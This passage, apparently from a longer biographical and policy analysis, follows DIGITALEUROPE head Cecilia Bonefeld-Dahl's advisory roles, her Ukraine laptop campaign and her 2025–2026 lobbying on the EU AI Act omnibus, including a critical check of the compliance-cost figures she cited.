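While DIGITALEUROPE lobbied on the AI Act, Bonefeld-Dahl joined several other bodies. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2020), Denmark nominated her, and in July 2020 NATO's Secretary General chose her for a new group of 12 advisers on emerging and disruptive technologies. The group advised NATO on its innovation work, including the DIANA start-up accelerator and the NATO Innovation Fund.

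NATO (2021) listed her as a member of its first advisory group for 2020 to 2022. Its biography of her wrongly called her "the lead" on the expert group on AI, which Ala-Pietilä chaired. In autumn 2022, NATO appointed a second group with a Danish member it did not name, so it is unclear whether she served again (NATO, 2022).

Gaia-X members elected Bonefeld-Dahl to their board in June 2021 for a two-year term. Gaia-X is a European project to help companies share data and use cloud services under common rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) reported that seven of its members, including Airbus, SAP and Siemens, also won seats. With Bonefeld-Dahl, they held eight of the 24 elected seats. She wanted the project to focus on a few practical trials that could start in 2022 and 2023.

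She also became an independent member of the supervisory board of EIT Digital, which supports digital start-ups and teaches entrepreneurship. The board helps set the organisation's strategy and appoints its management. EIT Digital's announcement is undated but describes her as a member of the expert group on AI, so it dates from between 2018 and 2020.

By June 2021 she was in the Stakeholder Cybersecurity Certification Group, which advises the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on schemes for certifying the security of digital products. Her European Commission biography lists three more posts without dates:

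- the Commission's Industrial Forum, which advises on industrial policy
- its High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which advises on priorities for technical standards
- the digital transformation taskforce of the B20, a business group that makes recommendations to the G20 governments

The standardisation forum is probably the most relevant to the AI Act. Companies can use official technical standards to show that they comply with the law, so a decision about standards can affect their costs as much as a change in the law.

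These posts show that governments and EU officials regularly asked her for advice, and that she could raise the industry's concerns without having to request a meeting. Denmark's nomination also suggests that she was still well regarded there. But several of the posts probably came with her job as head of DIGITALEUROPE.

A list of her advisory posts does not show what she proposed in meetings or whether anyone acted on it. The AI Act is a useful test of her influence because her position in late 2023 is on record. The upper tier of rules became law even though she had good access and the EU's three largest countries also opposed strict rules. She may still have been influential, since the rules might have been stricter without the industry's campaign.

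### Support for Ukraine

On 1 December 2022 the Commission, Ukraine's digital ministry and DIGITALEUROPE launched a campaign to collect computers for schools, hospitals and public offices in the regions worst hit by the war. About 70,000 Ukrainian teachers needed laptops, according to the European Commission's *Laptops for Ukraine* (2022). DIGITALEUROPE handled donations from individuals and smaller donors in Belgium, while companies could send larger donations through the EU's civil protection mechanism.

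Bonefeld-Dahl accepted the Ukraine Peace Prize on DIGITALEUROPE's behalf in March 2023. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) said the prize recognised the laptop campaign and other help since the early days of the invasion. Other organisations received it too, so it was closer to an official thank-you than to a competitive award. *Mastercard receives Ukraine Peace Prize* (Bedir, 2023) reports that Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, presented one to the payments company in January 2023.

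She travelled to Kyiv that September to meet Fedorov and sign an agreement to cooperate on cybersecurity, AI skills and digital infrastructure. Two weeks earlier, Ursula von der Leyen had announced the campaign's first delivery, of just over 1,000 devices, according to European Pravda's *A Thousand Laptops and Tablets Donated by Europeans Arrive in Ukraine* (2023). *Laptops for Ukraine*, on the Ukrainian government site Digital State UA, reports that the campaign had delivered more than 19,000 devices by the time it ended in September 2025.

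## The campaign to amend the AI Act and her present role, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act became law in 2024, but its requirements were due to take effect in stages. The rules for high-risk uses such as exam scoring were due to apply from August 2026, and those for products containing high-risk AI, such as machines and medical devices, from August 2027. DIGITALEUROPE had lost the argument over general-purpose models in 2023 and now concentrated on these products, which members such as Siemens make.

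### Annex I, Sections A and B

The campaign centred on Annex I of the Act, which lists existing EU product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on machinery, medical devices, radio equipment, toys and lifts. Section B includes those on cars, aircraft and marine equipment.

A company that makes industrial robots might want to add a camera system that stops a robot's arm when a worker comes too close. The AI Act would generally count this system as high-risk because it protects people from injury. The original Act put machinery in Section A, so the company had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for the camera system as well as the EU's Machinery Regulation for the robot.

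If machinery were in Section B, the company would follow only the machinery law. The Commission would have to write AI requirements into that law, and until then the AI Act's main high-risk duties would not apply to the camera.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted every product placed under Section B. In its *Q&A* (2026), it argued that a robot maker under Section A had to run two assessments that "cannot be merged into one". Later in the document, it acknowledged that the Act lets one inspection body check both sets of requirements in a single procedure.

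Its practical objections were stronger. An inspection body needs separate approval to check AI Act requirements, and only about 20 of the 44 bodies that inspect medical devices planned to apply for it. Official technical standards for AI were also late. Some manufacturers may check their own products if they follow such standards, but without the standards they would have to pay an outside inspector.

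### From the first recommendations to the omnibus

In its *Digital simplification package* of 4 June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE proposed merging the two sections. It also asked lawmakers to delay each high-risk requirement until 12 months after the relevant standard appeared. Companies need time to adapt to a standard, but industry helps write the standards, and under this rule slow work on them would have postponed the requirements.

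In the same list, DIGITALEUROPE proposed abolishing the public register of high-risk systems, denying authorities access to source code, and exempting AI systems already on the market unless their design changed significantly. It also wanted to replace assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights with the data protection assessments that companies already carry out. It conceded that the two differ in focus, since a data protection assessment covers only the use of personal data. In an executive brief published the same day, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) called for a 50 percent cut in reporting burdens. The Commission had promised cuts of at least 25 percent for large companies and 35 percent for smaller ones.

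Others wanted a delay too. In June, Poland suggested a pause, the Czech Republic asked for at least two years, and Airbus and Mistral AI joined an open letter calling for two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission refused. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 4 July. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, accused the Commission of risking fundamental rights to benefit large technology companies. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara thought a delay was acceptable but worried that a long one would make the law lose momentum.

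The Commission changed its mind within five months and published the AI omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, on 19 November 2025. The omnibus was part of a larger package on digital rules, described in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*. High-risk duties would start once the Commission decided that standards and guidance were ready. Without such a decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to a Council of the EU document.

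There was a good case for some delay. *Making digital regulation work*, a March 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, said about 35 standards were planned and estimated that a company needs six to 12 months to implement just one. Most of the standards would be finished only months before the original deadline.

In December the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a separate health law package. DIGITALEUROPE could point out that the Commission had accepted its argument for one of the most closely regulated products on the list.

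### The call to split the omnibus

On 16 February 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl asked the Parliament and Council to separate the delay from the other amendments. Lawmakers had to adopt the delay before August, and she feared they would rush through weak reforms to meet that date. "Rushing may secure a delay – but it will freeze unresolved problems for years," she said in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026).

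The association's position paper, *AI omnibus* (2026), noted that EU laws had taken about 20 months on average to pass in the previous parliamentary term, and that the AI Act had taken 39. There was also a precedent for splitting a proposal. In 2025 the Parliament had approved a delay to sustainability reporting rules less than two months after the Commission proposed it, and left the substance of the rules for later.

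A split would also have helped industry in a way she did not mention. Once the delay was secured, companies could have pressed for deeper changes without the risk that failed talks would leave the old deadlines in force.

She repeated the request in March with other industry associations, in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). Lawmakers did not split the omnibus.

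### The cost figures

On 13 March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl set out her economic case in an article for The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026). She wrote that a company with 50 workers whose AI product counted as high-risk would pay between €320,000 and €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, which could take up to 40 percent of its profits.

The €320,000 comes from the same 2021 study as the figure in her joint letter of 2023. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out the study for the Commission with two consultancies. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS explained that setting up a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000. Such a system consists of the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects its products. Bonefeld-Dahl's figure is near the top of that range, so this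 expense probably accounts for most of it.

CEPS stressed that only a company with no quality management system would pay the full amount, and that later products would cost less. This seriously weakens her argument, because she was writing about companies that already follow strict safety rules. DIGITALEUROPE itself pointed out in April that makers of medical devices must already have quality management systems.

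Her source for the €600,000 was a 2025 study by the German AI Association, published with the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. Her footnote lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The operating costs are inconsistent with her claim that later costs would be at most €150,000 a year. The certification cost depends on whether a company needs an outside inspector, which depends partly on the missing standards.

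The €150,000 is harder to trace. The joint statement attributed it to "the Commission's own analysis", but its footnote covers only the other two amounts. CEPS estimated that maintaining a quality management system would cost €71,400 a year. The higher figure may include other recurring costs.

A 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also contained a 40 percent figure. According to The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021), the Center predicted that compliance costs of up to €400,000 would reduce a smaller company's profits by 40 percent. According to ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission's Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, such a calculation assumes a company with a turnover of €10 million, a profit margin of 10 percent and no existing quality management system. That company's annual profit would be €1 million, 40 percent of which is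 €400,000.

DIGITALEUROPE gave a similar range, 30 to 40 percent, for the €600,000 estimate. At the same profit margin, €600,000 is 40 percent of profits only if the company's turnover is €15 million, or €300,000 per worker in a firm of 50. Even then, the company would lose that 40 percent in the first year. An annual cost of €150,000 would take 10 percent of its profits.

All these estimates measure the cost of meeting the AI Act's requirements, but the campaign was about the cost of meeting them twice. DIGITALEUROPE insisted that under Section B "all high-risk obligations remain". If so, a machine maker would still pay for most of the work after the change and save only the cost of the duplicated part. Neither her article nor the joint statement gave a separate figure for that part.

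### The projected fall in AI investment

Bonefeld-Dahl also wrote that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20 percent. She gave no source, but DIGITALEUROPE later cited a Center for Data Innovation report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), for the same claim. In it, Benjamin Mueller predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The €31 billion in her headline is almost certainly his figure too.

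Mueller had based his estimate on the CEPS study, and CEPS called the result "grossly exaggerated". CEPS had calculated that compliance would add about 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system if the developer did none of the required work already. According to CEPS, Mueller had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. Adding 17 percent to a tenth of all spending would raise the total by 1.7 percent, and by less if some developers already do part of the required work.

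Mueller had argued a few weeks earlier, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), that the debate depended on how many systems the law would treat as high-risk. He also defended counting the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff considered this misleading, because most companies developing AI already had one. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) adds that the estimate left out hard-to-quantify costs, such as the loss of entrepreneurs who move abroad.

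CEPS was defending its own work, and it accepted that researchers could challenge its 10 percent assumption. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised both the Commission's analysis and the Center's. But CEPS was right that a cost limited to high-risk systems cannot be attributed to every AI project. Bonefeld-Dahl used the 20 percent figure more than four years after CEPS's rebuttal and did not mention it.

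In her own article, she wrote that complying with the AI Act costs an estimated €3.3 billion a year. That is €16.5 billion over five years, about half the amount in the headline.

She put the cost of all EU regulation at around €500 billion a year "under some estimates", and named DIGITALEUROPE as the source in a footnote. She explained the method in an article that January, *Europe's problem is not tech innovation, it is scalability* (2026). DIGITALEUROPE took an estimate of €150 billion for 2014 and increased it by 12 percent every year, the rise its members had reported for a single year. In March she wrote that members' compliance costs had risen by 13 percent over six years. At that rate, the 2014 figure would have grown to less than €190 billion.

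A start-up with no quality management system and one high-risk product could still face costs close to those she described. The figures are much less reliable for established manufacturers or the whole economy.

### "No evidence of harm"

Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that there was "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight" of AI in these industries. She cited no accident data. She may still be right, because manufacturers of machines and medical devices already have to show that their products are safe. She wanted regulators to look for gaps in the existing laws and add AI rules where they found any.

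However, she also said that many companies were still keen to develop AI safety functions. If few such products are in use, a lack of accidents is weak evidence that they will be safe. In any case, EU product law requires manufacturers to deal with foreseeable dangers before they sell a machine. The case for acting early is that AI can fail in ways that the older tests were not designed to find.

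In one of her examples, animals at an unnamed manufacturer kept setting off the light barriers that protect people from machinery, which stopped production at night. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements. This was a loss if the camera worked. But a light barrier stops the machine whatever crosses it, while the camera system has to distinguish people from other objects first. If it misclassified a crouching worker as an animal, the machine could keep running. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for evidence that the system reliably recognises all kinds of people.

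The paperwork she listed included data protection impact assessments, which DIGITALEUROPE had acknowledged in 2025 were already compulsory under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Her second example was a car company whose employees create 300 small AI apps a week. She warned that the Act could treat each app as a new generative AI model. That seems unlikely, because an app that uses a model is not itself a model. DIGITALEUROPE had mentioned in its 2025 recommendations that, under forthcoming guidelines, even a modified model would count as new only above a threshold of computing power.

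### Opposition and the final deal

The European Parliament backed the full merger of Sections A and B on 26 March 2026. On 7 April, 32 organisations published an open letter against it, warning of a "structural gap" in the protection of consumers, patients and fundamental rights. The signatories included the digital rights network EDRi, the consumer organisation BEUC, and associations of doctors and hospitals.

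Their argument drew on a finding by TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to the German inspection industry, that 11 of the 12 product laws in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. Moving the products to Section B would therefore exempt them in practice until the Commission added such requirements, which an association of inspection companies thought could take five to ten years. The German trade union confederation DGB feared for people who work alongside machines.

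DIGITALEUROPE answered that the Commission could add the requirements through secondary legislation, which is much faster than passing 12 new laws. It also noted that inspection companies would earn money from compulsory assessments, which is a fair reason to treat their timetable with caution but does not apply to EDRi or the DGB. DIGITALEUROPE argued that the merger would keep the rules consistent, quoting a clause from the Parliament's text under which the new product rules "shall not go beyond" the AI Act. That clause does not address the critics' worry that the Commission would require less than the Act does, because it only stops the Commission from requiring more.

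Agence Europe's *EU27 define their 'red lines' for negotiations with European Parliament* reported that several member states also strongly opposed the merger. On 7 May, negotiators compromised by moving only machinery to Section B. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that the Commission must add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The robot maker from the earlier example will therefore have one law to follow. If the Commission meets its deadline, the requirements will be ready by the time the AI Act's duties begin for other products, avoiding the long gap that critics feared.

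High-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as exam scoring and on 2 August 2028 for the products still in Section A. The Commission had already proposed these as the final dates in November, so the spring campaign did not produce them. Negotiators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which no longer covers AI that only improves efficiency, convenience or quality control, unless a failure could endanger health or safety.

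Medical devices stayed in Section A, despite the Commission's proposal in December, and so did radio equipment. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explained that the Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already contains similar ones for AI. If TÜV AI.Lab's count is right, there will be few such cases at first. The public register that DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish also survived, with slightly less paperwork.

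Some amendments made the law stricter. They banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, and introduced fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for failing to give certain customers the information they need to comply. In 2023, Bonefeld-Dahl had wanted companies to settle such responsibilities between themselves.

"Draghi 1, Red Tape 0," she said of the deal, referring to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. She also said lawmakers had "dropped the ball" on medical technology and connectivity. DIGITALEUROPE said in its press release *AI omnibus* (2026) that the machinery change would save a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in the first year. It thereby treated the whole estimated cost of compliance as duplication, though it had promised a month earlier that all the obligations would remain.

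The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, just over seven months after the Commission's proposal. The machinery reform passed despite the hurry that Bonefeld-Dahl had warned about in February. Her warning was more accurate for medical devices, whose makers got an extra year but are still subject to both laws.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only postponed the problem. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so this criticism comes from the opposite direction to EDRi's. It is fair for most high-risk systems, whose duties will apply later but largely unchanged, though too harsh for machinery.

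### Her present role

Bonefeld-Dahl was still Director-General on 7 October 2026, when Tech.eu published a profile of her headlined "Europe can't regulate its way to tech leadership". Much of her recent work concerns how Europe's technology companies can grow. In April 2025, when DIGITALEUROPE (2025) welcomed a Commission plan for AI, she said "we're still missing one thing: market demand". She wanted governments to create that demand by buying technology together and offering investment incentives across the EU.

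She developed the argument in her January 2026 article, where she wrote that Europe has "a scalability problem" rather than an innovation problem. Each country buys technology under its own system and has its own tax incentives, so a company that succeeds in one must start again in the next. She had made a similar complaint about capital for Danish firms more than ten years earlier. She reported that only 8 percent of DIGITALEUROPE's members felt positive about Europe's business outlook, compared with 30 percent in 2023.

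In February, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called for joint procurement, EU-level investment and common tax incentives, and pointed to US federal spending as a model. By September it wanted a quarter of the EU budget for energy and digital technology, and permits for electricity grids within 12 months, according to Tech.eu's *Tech leaders call for 25% of EU budget* (2026). Its members would be well placed to win many of the resulting contracts. The proposals would also require national governments to give up some control over what they buy and whom they support, which is probably a bigger obstacle than any digital regulation.

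DIGITALEUROPE still claims to represent more than 56,000 businesses. According to her biography for the Copenhagen Democracy Summit, Ukraine's defence ministry gave her a Defence Recognition Award in 2025. The biography does not give the reason for the award.

Her articles in January and March 2026 list her as a member of the Commission's Industrial Forum and of NATO's advisory group on emerging technologies. The Copenhagen biography, from May, puts the NATO work in the past, saying she "has also advised NATO". Her membership may have ended that spring, or the magazine may have reused an old description.
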